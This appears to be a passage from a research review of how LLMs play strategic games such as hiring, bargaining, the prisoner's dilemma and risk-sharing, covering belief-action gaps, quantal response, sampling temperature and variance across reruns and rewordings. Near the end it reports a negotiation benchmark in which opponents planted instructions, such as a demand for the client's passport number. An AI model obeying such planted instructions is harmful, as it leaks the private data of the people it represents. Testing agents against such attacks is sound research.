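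The calculated response earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. That count overstates the problem, because a model that picks the better action with probability 0.99 still earns slightly less than a program that always picks it. The size of the shortfall is a better measure. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34 percent of the possible gain over random choice, and acting on the probe's estimate would have recovered 96 percent of the gain it missed.

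The gap also appeared when the models stated their beliefs in words, which weakens the objection that the probe finds information the model never uses and that calling it a belief is misleading. Part of the cause was a simple preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was B. Swapping the order of the options did not remove this preference.

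The researchers also wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a great deal and reduced the letter bias, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. Given the estimate, the models only had to compare two expected payoffs, which suggests that they failed at the third ability as well as the fourth.

In a later check with GPT-5.4 mini, best-responding to the model's own stated belief raised the expected payoff in only 8.5 percent of two-action games, compared with 28.1 percent of three-action games.

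This is a reason for caution when the receiver in a sender–receiver game answers with a single word. A model playing the employer can have an accurate posterior in its activations, or even state one when asked, and still make the wrong offer. If the options are labelled with letters, the experimenter should also shuffle them.

### Beliefs that lead the action

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reason before it moved. The model played 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The prompt showed up to ten past rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70 percent.

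The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer. For all five opponents, the model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its choice of action did. The action settled at a median of 98 percent of the way through the reasoning.

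| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after reasoning | Probability of the optimal action, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Chooses at random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Cooperates until the first defection, then always defects | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Copies the model's last move (tit for tat) | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

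Correct beliefs generally went with better actions, except against the random opponent. The model rarely identified that opponent but still played well, because it tended to defect when unsure and defecting is the best response to a random player. A good move there is therefore no evidence that the model understood its opponent. The 0.88 in the fourth row is also less impressive than it looks, because defection is optimal there only after a first defection has permanently ended cooperation.

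Reasoning made the model play worse only against tit for tat. Always cooperating with this opponent yields 3/0.3 = 10 points, while always defecting yields 5 + 0.7 × 1/0.3 = 7.33. The model often misidentified tit for tat as an opponent that always defects, and the best response to such an opponent is to defect. In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final identification was wrong, the correct one had appeared earlier in its reasoning.

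The mistake also perpetuates itself. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, the visible history is the same whether the opponent always defects or plays tit for tat, and only a cooperative move can distinguish the two. Cooperating once loses a point if the opponent always defects, but raises the expected total from 3.33 to 7 if it plays tit for tat. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when the chance of tit for tat is above about 21 percent. A player who responds only to the most likely opponent will never find out which one it faces. Similarly, an employer who stops reading a professor's letters won't notice if they become honest.

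### Do the findings conflict?

| | Sobotka and colleagues | Tirapongprasert and colleagues | *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Four models from 2026 |
| Game | Random payoffs, two actions | Prisoner's dilemma | Four games with a known chain of best responses |
| Written reasoning before the move | No, a single letter | Yes | Yes |
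| Source of the belief | Activations, or a separate question | Multiple-choice question during the reasoning | The reasoning itself |
| Test | Payoff lost compared with a best response to the belief | Whether belief and action move together | Whether the action is a best response to the belief |

The findings are mostly compatible. Sobotka and colleagues measured how much payoff the models lost given their beliefs, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured whether the models' actions changed when their beliefs did. A model can do well on the second measure and poorly on the first. For example, if its chance of picking the better action rises from 0.3 to 0.6 as its belief improves, its actions are strongly linked to its beliefs, but it still loses much of the payoff.

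Written reasoning probably also explains part of the difference. A model that has just written "the opponent always cooperates" can use that sentence when it chooses, whereas a model that must answer with one letter has to choose without writing out any steps. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in a scratchpad, mostly lost the letter bias. But the studies also differ in their models and games, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to reasoning. To isolate its effect, a study could give one model the same random games with and without reasoning, and measure the regret against the model's own stated belief each time.

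A model's stated belief may also be incomplete. In one tit-for-tat round, Tirapongprasert and colleagues decoded words such as "exploit" from the model's activations 605 tokens before the idea appeared in its text. An action that looks inconsistent with the written belief could be consistent with an idea the model had not yet written down.

### Quantal response

All of these tests treat a best response as something a player either makes or misses. Quantal response is a softer standard, in which better actions are more likely but never certain. In the usual version, the probability of action *a*, with expected payoff U(*a*), is

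P(*a*) = exp(λU(*a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(λU) over all actions.

The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best one. In between, the more payoff a mistake loses, the less often the player makes it.

This changes the professor's best commitment. Suppose the employer in the hiring game has λ = 10. When a recommendation arrives, hiring is worth (1 − 2η)/(1 + 2η) and refusing is worth 0.

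| η | Probability that a recommended student gets the job | Professor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.399 |
| 0.3 | 0.924 | 0.493 |
| 0.45 | 0.629 | 0.398 |
| 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.335 |

The professor now earns hardly more from the textbook answer of just under 1/2 than the 0.333 he would earn from honesty. The best η is about 0.3, so a sender who chooses 0.3 may be allowing for an imperfect receiver. A test with 0.499 as the correct answer would count that choice as a mistake.

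*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* has this problem in its second experiment. The models saw 30 of the opponent's past moves, which a program had generated by quantal response, instead of being told the opponent's level. The researchers rescaled each game's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before applying λ, and their main results use λ = 10. They scored an answer as correct if it was the best response to the opponent's most likely move, but the best response to a noisy opponent can be quite different. The table shows three cases, assuming the next move comes from the same distribution as the history.

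| Game and opponent's most likely move | Scored as correct | Its expected payoff | Best choice | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, 52 | 50 | 68.3 | 68 | 70.2 |
| Auction in which both sides pay their bids, 3 | 4 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Splitting a prize of 20, demand of 17 | 16 | 5.7 | 13 | 9.4 |

Accuracy was at most 2.5 percent in the prize-splitting game and 10 to 18 percent in the auction. Counting answers within one level as correct raised accuracy in the auction to between 78 and 90 percent. One would expect this pattern from models that sensibly allowed for noise, but it doesn't prove that they did.

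The researchers also describe a failure in the number game, but the models' usual choice was better than the supposedly correct one, so it need not reflect a gap between belief and action. Against the deepest opponent, the models identified its usual move of 52 almost exactly, yet they played 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Playing 50 earns its bonus only when the opponent plays 52, which happens about 76 percent of the time. It would have to happen more than 83 percent of the time for 50 to beat 70. Playing 70 has a regret of about 0.2, compared with 2.0 for 50.

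### What a fitted λ measures

Economists estimate λ from people's choices. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (March 2026) used it as a rationality score for LLMs, but they later published a correction that withdrew many of their results.

Their main game is closer to sender–receiver games than the other games in this section, because the players send messages about private information. Each player gets a secret value from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who challenges the other's claim gains 4 points if the claim is a bluff and loses 2 if it is true. In the equilibrium they calculated, one in three claims of each number from 3 upwards is a bluff, so a challenge gains an average of 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 points.

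The corrected estimates of λ are 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.85 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.62 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These estimates do not show that GPT-4o-mini is the most rational of the five.

One reason is the sampling temperature. An LLM gives each possible next word a score, and its sampler picks words with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a model's score for each action is κ times the action's expected payoff, U. It then picks each action with probability proportional to exp((κ/T)U), which is quantal response with λ = κ/T. An observer can estimate only this ratio from the model's choices. A model with κ = 1 at a temperature of 1 behaves the same as one with κ = 0.5 at a temperature of 0.5, although payoffs affect the first model's scores twice as much.

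Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their main data at a temperature of 1, so their estimates describe each model together with its provider's sampler. Their temperature comparison had only ten games per setting, too few to separate the model's effect from the sampler's. Access to the model's scores before sampling would help. But when a model reasons before it chooses, temperature affects every word of the reasoning, so dividing the scores by T no longer describes how temperature affects the choice.

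Fitted λ values also aren't comparable between games with different stakes, because multiplying all payoffs by ten divides λ by ten. The payoff formula used for the estimates came from the first version of the paper and doesn't match the game the models played. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ and bluffed least, in about 11 percent of the cases where its value was 3 or lower.

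Two models have no valid estimate. Kimi K2 Thinking returned an empty answer in 1,274 of 1,280 cases because its hidden reasoning had used up the 1,024-token limit, and the program silently recorded a default move. GPT-5-mini had the same problem in 1,101 cases. In a prisoner's dilemma the default was to defect, and the first version of the paper interpreted Kimi's missing answers as well-timed strategic defection.

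### Responding to one guess

Random-looking choices can also come from uncertainty about the opponent. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026) proposes posterior-sampling best response as a model of how LLMs play. The player assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using, draws one strategy according to those probabilities, and plays a best response to it as if the opponent were certain to use it.

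Suppose an employer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the professor is honest and a 40 percent chance that the professor recommends everyone. Following the recommendations earns 1/3 in the first case and loses 1/3 in the second, so the expected payoff from following them is 0.067. The ordinary best response is therefore to always follow them. An employer who samples from this belief follows them only 60 percent of the time and earns 0.04 on average, which is 0.027 less.

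Kang proves that, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, this loss can't exceed the probability that two independent draws would differ. Here that limit is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, while the actual loss on that scale is only about 0.013. The limit shrinks as the player becomes more certain, falling to 0.095 at 95 percent confidence.

Sampling and quantal response predict different errors. If every payoff were ten times larger, a quantal employer would make fewer mistakes, but a sampling employer would follow the letters just as often. More evidence about the professor would make the sampling employer nearly consistent, while a quantal employer would still make mistakes when the options were close in value. An experimenter could therefore tell the two models apart by changing the stakes and the amount of evidence separately.

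The main theorem concerns games repeated forever. It guarantees that players who reason this way will eventually play in a way that is close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, along the path that play actually takes. It needs several assumptions:

- Every player sees every action. In the basic version the players also know the payoffs, and an extension lets them learn their own from noisy results.
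- Each player considers a finite list of opposing strategies that includes the true one.
- What happens in the game eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response.
- The game is not one of a class in which no player can secure enough by committing to a single action. This excludes matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors.

The theorem doesn't say how long convergence takes or which equilibrium the players will reach. In cheap talk, babbling would qualify.

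It also doesn't directly cover sender–receiver games, because the state is hidden. An honest professor and one who picks students at random both recommend a third of the students. An employer who refuses everyone and never learns how the students turned out can't tell the two professors apart, so the third assumption fails.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

In Kang's own experiments, Qwen 3.5-27B read the history and picked one label from a list of possible opposing strategies. A program, not the LLM, then found the best response by simulating several replies to that strategy and choosing the one with the highest payoff. Kang compared this system with the unaided model and with a version that predicted only the opponent's next move and responded to it. In theory, the one-step version can settle into an equilibrium of a single round but generally can't sustain cooperation that depends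 on future rewards. Kang reports that simulations of five repeated games were consistent with this.

The success of such a system shows that the model's guess about the opponent was good enough to use, but not that the model could have worked out the reply or would have played it. The same is true of the search for letter-writing prompts, where a solver calculated the equilibrium of each table of payoffs, and of the clothing brand whose discounts came from a program.

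If a program starts from the model's own belief and earns more than the model does, the difference is the payoff the model lost at the third and fourth abilities. Llama 3.1 70B lost a lot, while GPT-5.4 mini lost little with two actions and more with three. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may already respond well or its belief may be too poor for any calculation to help.

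An exact calculation can't correct a wrong prediction. If a professor recommends 45 percent of weak students, an employer should hire every student with a recommendation. A model that predicts 55 percent will reject all of them, even if it uses a program that calculates the best response without error.

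## How much choices vary across repeated runs and rewordings

A program that calculates a best response always gives the same answer for the same numbers. But a language model playing the employer may hire a student in one run and refuse an identical student in the next, and its choice may also change if the experimenter rewords the rules. A single run could therefore be unrepresentative, and two models could differ less from each other than two runs of the same model do.

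### Where the spread comes from

Suppose one LLM plays the professor and another plays the employer, for ten students. The employer's total payoff can differ between runs for five reasons.

| Source | In the hiring game | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Which students are excellent, and which weak ones get a letter | Reuse the same draws, or score expected payoffs |
| Token sampling | The words the employer generates, and so its decision | Set the temperature to zero |
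| Computation | Rounding differences that tip a close choice between two words | Make the server calculate in a fixed order |
| The opponent | The η that the professor chooses | Replace the professor with a script |
| Wording | How the prompt describes the game | Use a single prompt |

Random draws alone can make good play look bad. If the professor commits to η = 0.3 and the employer follows every recommendation, each student gives the employer a payoff of 1 with probability 1/3, −1 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0. The expected payoff is 0.133 per student, but the average over ten students has a standard deviation of 0.23. Even an employer who plays perfectly will have a negative total payoff in roughly one in five groups of ten students. Scoring each decision by its expected payoff removes this noise, because the score no longer depends on which students were drawn.

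*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests LLMs that negotiate refunds, bills and sales on someone's behalf. The other side's offers and the represented person's replies follow fixed rules, so neither adds random variation of its own. Each model also gets the same sampling seeds, so the same random numbers drive its choice of words. Reruns still vary because the software that runs the models doesn't reproduce its calculations exactly.

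### o3's twelve runs

Lin and colleagues reported the mean and standard deviation of o3's payoff as proposer in each of their 87 settings. In the one-shot settings, the players' payoffs took so few values that readers can nearly reconstruct the individual runs from these two numbers.

| Setting | Agreements | Average ± standard deviation | A mix of runs that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75: abstract persuasion, sender proposes | 11 of 12 | 0.61 ± 0.19 | 11 at 2/3, one at 0 |
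| 78: grading, sender proposes | 10 of 12 | 0.55 ± 0.26 | 10 at 2/3, two at 0 |
| 80: products, coin flip | 12 of 12 | 0.53 ± 0.17 | 7 at 2/3, five at 1/3 |
| 76: grading, coin flip | 12 of 12 | 0.44 ± 0.16 | 4 at 2/3, eight at 1/3 |
| 77: grading, coin flip | 11 of 12 | 0.39 ± 0.19 | 3 at 2/3, eight at 1/3, one at 0 |
| 27: bargaining over a total of 1 | 7 of 12 | 0.58 ± 0.51 | 7 at 1, five at 0 |

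The payoff in setting 75 is 0.61 ± 0.19, and the whole standard deviation comes from a single refusal rather than from payoffs scattered around 0.61. In setting 78, where there are two refusals, the standard deviation is 0.26.

The receivers probably lost very little by refusing. The two players' payoffs add up to 2/3 after an agreement, so senders who earned 0.66 or more left the receiver with less than 0.01. If every sender in setting 75 had committed to η = 0.499, one refusal in 12 would give the sender's payoff a standard deviation of 0.19 but the receiver's only 0.0002. The published averages don't include the η that the receivers refused, so the receivers may have given up more in those runs.

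Indifference allows refusals but doesn't explain how often they happen. The one-shot bargaining settings show this well because each version of one sentence about the future has 192 runs.

| What the prompt said about later meetings | Refusals in 192 runs |
|---|---|
| The players will never meet again | 0 |
| They may meet again with their roles swapped | 9 |
| They may meet again in the same roles | 46 |

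o3 refused most often when it could expect to be the responder again next time, which is also when a reputation for refusing would be most valuable. Responders who accepted got next to nothing in all three groups, so if o3 had been choosing at random between two equally good options, it would have refused about as often in each. The pattern fits deliberate bargaining better than noise. Agreement was lowest, at 58 percent, in settings 12 and 27, both from the group with 46 refusals.

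The coin flip explains the spread in the persuasion settings where either player might propose, because a receiver who proposes can get at most half of what a sender can. Two players who always made the best proposal and always accepted would average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.17 from the coin flip alone. Setting 80 has an average of 0.53 and the same standard deviation. This explanation is an inference from the averages, because the published summary doesn't list who proposed in each run. Readers could check it against the logs that Lin and colleagues released.

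Similar arithmetic casts more doubt on the games with alternating offers. In the grading version, o3's 0.47 ± 0.17 is what five senders demanding 2/3 and seven receivers demanding 1/3 would give, and every run ended with the first offer. The players could have produced these figures without considering what would follow a refusal. In the version with products for sale, the result was 0.36 ± 0.10, which fits a mix of 2/3 and 1/3 only if the receiver proposed in 11 of the 12 runs. A fair coin would choose the receiver at least 11 times about 0.3 percent of the time. More likely, some senders offered a nearly equal split.

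### What twelve runs can establish

Eleven agreements in 12 runs give an observed rate of about 92 percent, with an exact binomial 95 percent confidence interval from 62 percent to nearly 100 percent. Even 12 agreements in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate of 74 percent. For the seven agreements in setting 27, the interval is 28 to 85 percent.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss. A receiver that refuses 5 percent of the time has a 54 percent chance of showing no refusals in 12 runs (0.95¹² = 0.54). An experimenter needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

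Comparisons need more runs still. Suppose the experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of runs per condition is then about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. Telling 90 percent from 60 takes about 30 runs per condition, telling 90 from 80 takes about 200, and telling 90 from 85 takes nearly 700. At the prices Lin and colleagues paid, 200 runs per setting would have cost about $4,500 instead of $269.

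The usual confidence interval for an average can also mislead when a few runs end in zero. In setting 75, it would run from 0.49 to 0.73, although no sender can earn more than 0.67 against a receiver who best-responds. Reporting the number of refusals separately from the average payoff after an agreement avoids this problem and is more informative.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Rounds within a single game aren't, so ten one-round games provide more information than one ten-round game. Variants of a single scenario aren't independent either. Liu's benchmark plays every situation against seven tactics, so it computes confidence intervals by resampling whole situations instead of individual negotiations.

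Liu ran 1,435 different scenarios once each. This gives a good estimate of a model's average performance, but it can't show how much the model varies within a scenario, because a model that fails a scenario once might always fail it or might usually succeed.

### Temperature zero is a different test

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring next word. Computers round each sum slightly, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place. A server may add in a different order depending on what other requests it is handling. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and that can change everything the model writes afterwards.

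The opposite danger is counting identical runs as separate evidence. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) had three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games of hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker. Each model played 10,000 hands against each of four opponents, with no memory of earlier hands. In 14 of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model saw only one prompt per seat for each set of legal moves. In those combinations, the game had no chance events and the opponent never varied its play, so at temperature zero the same hand repeated.

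In the other 46 combinations, Kingston and colleagues checked whether the model's action ever changed with the hidden-information state it faced. The action was the same in every state for 16 combinations at temperature zero and for five at temperature 0.2.

Temperature zero can hide a model's ability to respond to recommendations. For example, at a temperature of 1, a model playing the employer might hire 90 percent of recommended students and 60 percent of the others. At temperature zero, it would hire everyone and appear to ignore the recommendations. At 0.2, it would hire almost every recommended student and about 88 percent of the others, so its response to the recommendations would start to show.

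But an employer who gives "hire" a probability of 60 percent regardless of the letter would pass the same check at a temperature of 0.2. It hires everybody at temperature zero and refuses 12 percent of students at random at 0.2, so its action varies even though it still ignores the letters. With thousands of hands, a rare random slip is enough to take a combination off the list. The fall from 16 to five therefore shows that the result depends on the temperature, but not that the models were using the state. A better test would compare how often the model takes each action in each state.

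Other results from the same experiment hardly changed with temperature. The proportion of actions that were best responses to the model's own stated belief ranged from 39 to 53 percent across the three models at temperature zero, and from 40 to 54 percent at 0.2. Rerunning an experiment at a second temperature is an easy way to find out which of its findings are stable in this way.

### Small differences that grow

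When several models react to one another, changing one decision changes what the others see. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested this in November with a supply chain of four companies, each run by a separate LLM. A retailer orders from a distributor, the distributor from a factory, and the factory from a supplier. Each company sees only its own stock, cash and orders, plus a public message board. Each order gives the next company some information about demand, though this isn't a sender–receiver game.

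Amar measured how much each company's orders fluctuated relative to customer demand over 12 periods. In one condition, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. GPT-6 Luna played this condition twice, with the same prompts and customer demand.

| Demand sequence | Retailer, run 1 → run 2 | Factory, run 1 → run 2 | Supplier, run 1 → run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 → 13.6 | 88.6 → 132.6 | 8.0 → 134.2 |
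| 2 | 6.3 → 8.5 | 6.9 → 113.4 | 6.6 → 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 → 14.3 | 83.1 → 52.2 | 94.2 → 28.0 |

The retailers' figures were similar in both runs, but the supplier's orders, at the other end of the chain, fluctuated 17 times as much in one run as in the other. Customer demand was identical in both runs, so it can't explain the difference.

Reusing the demand sequence made this visible. A scripted ordering rule, which has no randomness of its own, also gave very different results from one sequence to another in the fire condition (an average of 120 for the supplier, with a standard deviation of 78). A large spread across the three sequences would therefore not be enough to tell whether the variation came from the demand or from the model.

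The fire's effect also changed in the rerun. In the second round, the fire appeared to multiply the fluctuation in the factory's orders by about six, while in the first round it made almost no difference. However, some failed calls affected the first round's games without a fire. A failed call counted as an order of zero, much as missing answers became defections in the first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 22 of its 288 decisions this way in the first round. In both rounds, the two models that Amar tested twice made orders fluctuate more than a rule of passing on each order unchanged, at every point in the chain.

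Two-player persuasion can magnify small differences because the employer's best response changes abruptly at η = 1/2. If the players meet repeatedly, one refusal can change every later proposal. Results should therefore vary more when two LLMs play repeatedly than when one LLM makes a single decision against a script.

### Consistent mistakes and useful randomness

A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a game about a shared risk. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, all six copies lose the units they kept, with a probability stated in the prompt.

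Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 units in every round in 99.7 percent of cases, across eleven levels of risk. At zero risk there was no loss to prevent, so each player gave up 20 of its 40 units without helping anyone. The run-to-run variance was close to zero, but the regret was 20 units. When the prompt added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, the average contribution at zero risk fell to 1.4.

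Some equilibria also require a player to vary their choices. In matching pennies, for example, a player who always picks heads will lose to any opponent who notices.

A single variance figure for the model's choices would treat three different kinds of variation alike. The professor's letters should vary from one weak student to the next, but a professor who announces η = 0.49 in one run and 0.51 in another makes a serious mistake half the time. An indifferent employer's choices can vary freely.

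Checking whether a professor randomizes as required takes a large sample. An employer who wants an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a professor who recommends 45 percent of weak students from one who recommends 50 percent would need to examine about 780 weak students. The employer also needs to check the order of the recommendations, because a professor who recommends every second weak student has the right frequency, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict the next letter.

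### Messages that steady later play

Two studies by researchers at Northeastern University report that LLMs behave more steadily when they can exchange messages first. Both use the same four open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and have two copies of a model play ten-round games with each other. Before each round, each player may send one free, non-binding sentence. Any private information is limited to what the player intends to do.

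*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (February 2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma presented in six contexts. It averages the cooperation rate in each round over 100 games, fits a smooth curve through the ten averages, and measures their typical distance from the curve. With messages, this distance was smaller in 20 of 24 combinations of model and context, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. For Qwen 2.5 7B in a business context, the distance fell from 0.41 to less than 0.01.

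*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) used four games and a more direct measure, the percentage of rounds in which a player changes its action from the round before. On average, this fell from 63.8 percent without messages to 18.9 percent with them.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Comparisons steadier / less steady, of 24 |
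|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 24 / 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 24 / 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 13 / 3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 10 / 2 |

The last column counts only differences that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. All five exceptions occurred when the prompt presented the game as a social or team interaction.

Most of the average effect of messages comes from breaking the players' habit of alternating between A and B. Qwen and Granite switched over 90 percent of the time, whereas a player who chooses at random each round, with fixed probabilities, switches at most half the time on average. Among Qwen's players, 91.5 percent switched at every opportunity. The models alternated even in a game where A is better than B whatever the other player does. Messages moved the players towards choosing A together, which raised their payoffs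 by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round.

The content of the messages explains only part of their effect. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues kept the history of play fixed, changed the latest message, and calculated how often the model would be expected to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 percentage points, and unrelated filler text reduced it by 7. For Falcon, the filler reduced it about as much as the real message did. But filler presented as coming from the partner made all four models less steady.

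Neither measure captures variance between runs. An employer that hires in every round of half the games and refuses in every round of the other half never switches within a game, yet it is equally likely to hire or refuse in the next one. The February study contains the reverse case. At temperature zero and without messages, Qwen and Granite usually got the worst kind of score, 0.52, which is about what one would expect if all the players switched back and forth in step. But the games were identical, so there was no variance between runs.

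That check at temperature zero also limits the finding. Messages made play steadier in only 11 of the 24 combinations and made no difference in another 11, mostly because play was already steady. In the remaining two, Falcon and Gemma in the social context, messages made perfectly steady play less steady. For Falcon, the distance from the curve rose from 0 to 0.43.

Messages stopped these small models from alternating between choices, but the alternation may be specific to them. A receiver that reasons at length before choosing might not alternate even without messages.

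### Equivalent wordings

Two prompts are equivalent if they give the player the same rules, payoffs, information and goal. A player with settled preferences should respond to both in the same way, apart from its normal variation between runs. To find out whether wording matters, an experimenter has to know how much the results vary between runs of the original prompt.

Huynh and colleagues ran that comparison. The table shows each player's average contribution, out of 40 units, over 20 games per condition.

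| Model | Original prompt | Rerun | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 35.1 | 35.6 | 31.8 | 20.6 | 35.1 |

Grok's average changed by 0.5 when the researchers repeated the original prompt and by 14.5 when they used the second rewording. Someone who had only rerun the original prompt would have thought that Grok reliably contributes far too much. For the other four models, rewording changed the average by no more than one unit.

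Average contributions can differ little between prompts even when the difference decides whether the group succeeds. Each player has to contribute 20 units on average for the group to succeed. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which leaves a group of six with 108 units instead of the 120 it needs. How often it contributed nothing in the last round varied widely between prompts.

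Other changes to the prompt had bigger effects, but they weren't equivalent rewordings. Removing two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised Qwen3-235B's contribution from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Telling players that only their own final payoff mattered lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 19.9 to 13.9. That instruction gives a player a new reason to contribute less, so the drop shouldn't count as inconsistency.

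The 87-setting experiment also tests sensitivity to the description, though it was not designed to. In 16 of its one-shot bargaining settings, the players might meet again in the same roles. These settings differ in their story, the total at stake and whether a coin picks the proposer, but the responder's problem is nearly the same in each. Agreement ranged from 58 to 92 percent across the 16 settings, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If every setting had the same true rate of 76 percent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 12 points in groups of 12 runs. There is therefore no sign that the story mattered, although moderate effects could easily go unnoticed in such small groups. But the sentence about meeting again had an effect far too large to be explained by chance.

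Kingston and colleagues found that the results for two models, OLMo and Mistral, reversed between two versions of the prompt. In the simplest poker game, OLMo ignored the state in 0 to 37 percent of its decisions, depending on the opponent, under the earlier version and in 100 percent under the later one. Mistral's rate fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 37 percent. A ranking of the two models by this measure would therefore depend on the prompt version.

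In an earlier study, *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in five languages, ten times per condition. They scored variation between repeats separately from variation between languages, and reported that the choice of language unexpectedly affected the payoffs. The models ran at their providers' default temperatures, 0.3 for Mistral and 0.9 to 1.0 for the others, so differences in their consistency may partly reflect those settings. The score for repeats suited the prisoner's dilemma but would have penalised ideal play in the other game they studied, a version of matching pennies.

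An opponent's wording can also matter, even when the rules stay the same. In Liu's benchmark, the other side sometimes adds false urgency or invents a legal limit, while making the same concessions as in the ordinary version. Across 17 open-weight models, these tactics hardly changed the rate of fully successful negotiations, which was 37 and 38 percent, compared with 38 percent in the ordinary version. The rate fell to 25 percent when the other side's message contained a planted instruction, such as a demand for the client's passport number. Obeying such an instruction is a different failure from sensitivity to phrasing, because the model treats the opponent's message as a command.

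For a fixed number of runs, spreading them over several wordings usually gives a more accurate estimate. Suppose a receiver accepts 76 percent of offers on average, and its true rate varies between equivalent prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An estimate from 200 runs of one prompt will typically miss the overall average by about 10 points, nearly all of it because of the wording. Running ten prompts 20 times each reduces the typical error to about 4 points.
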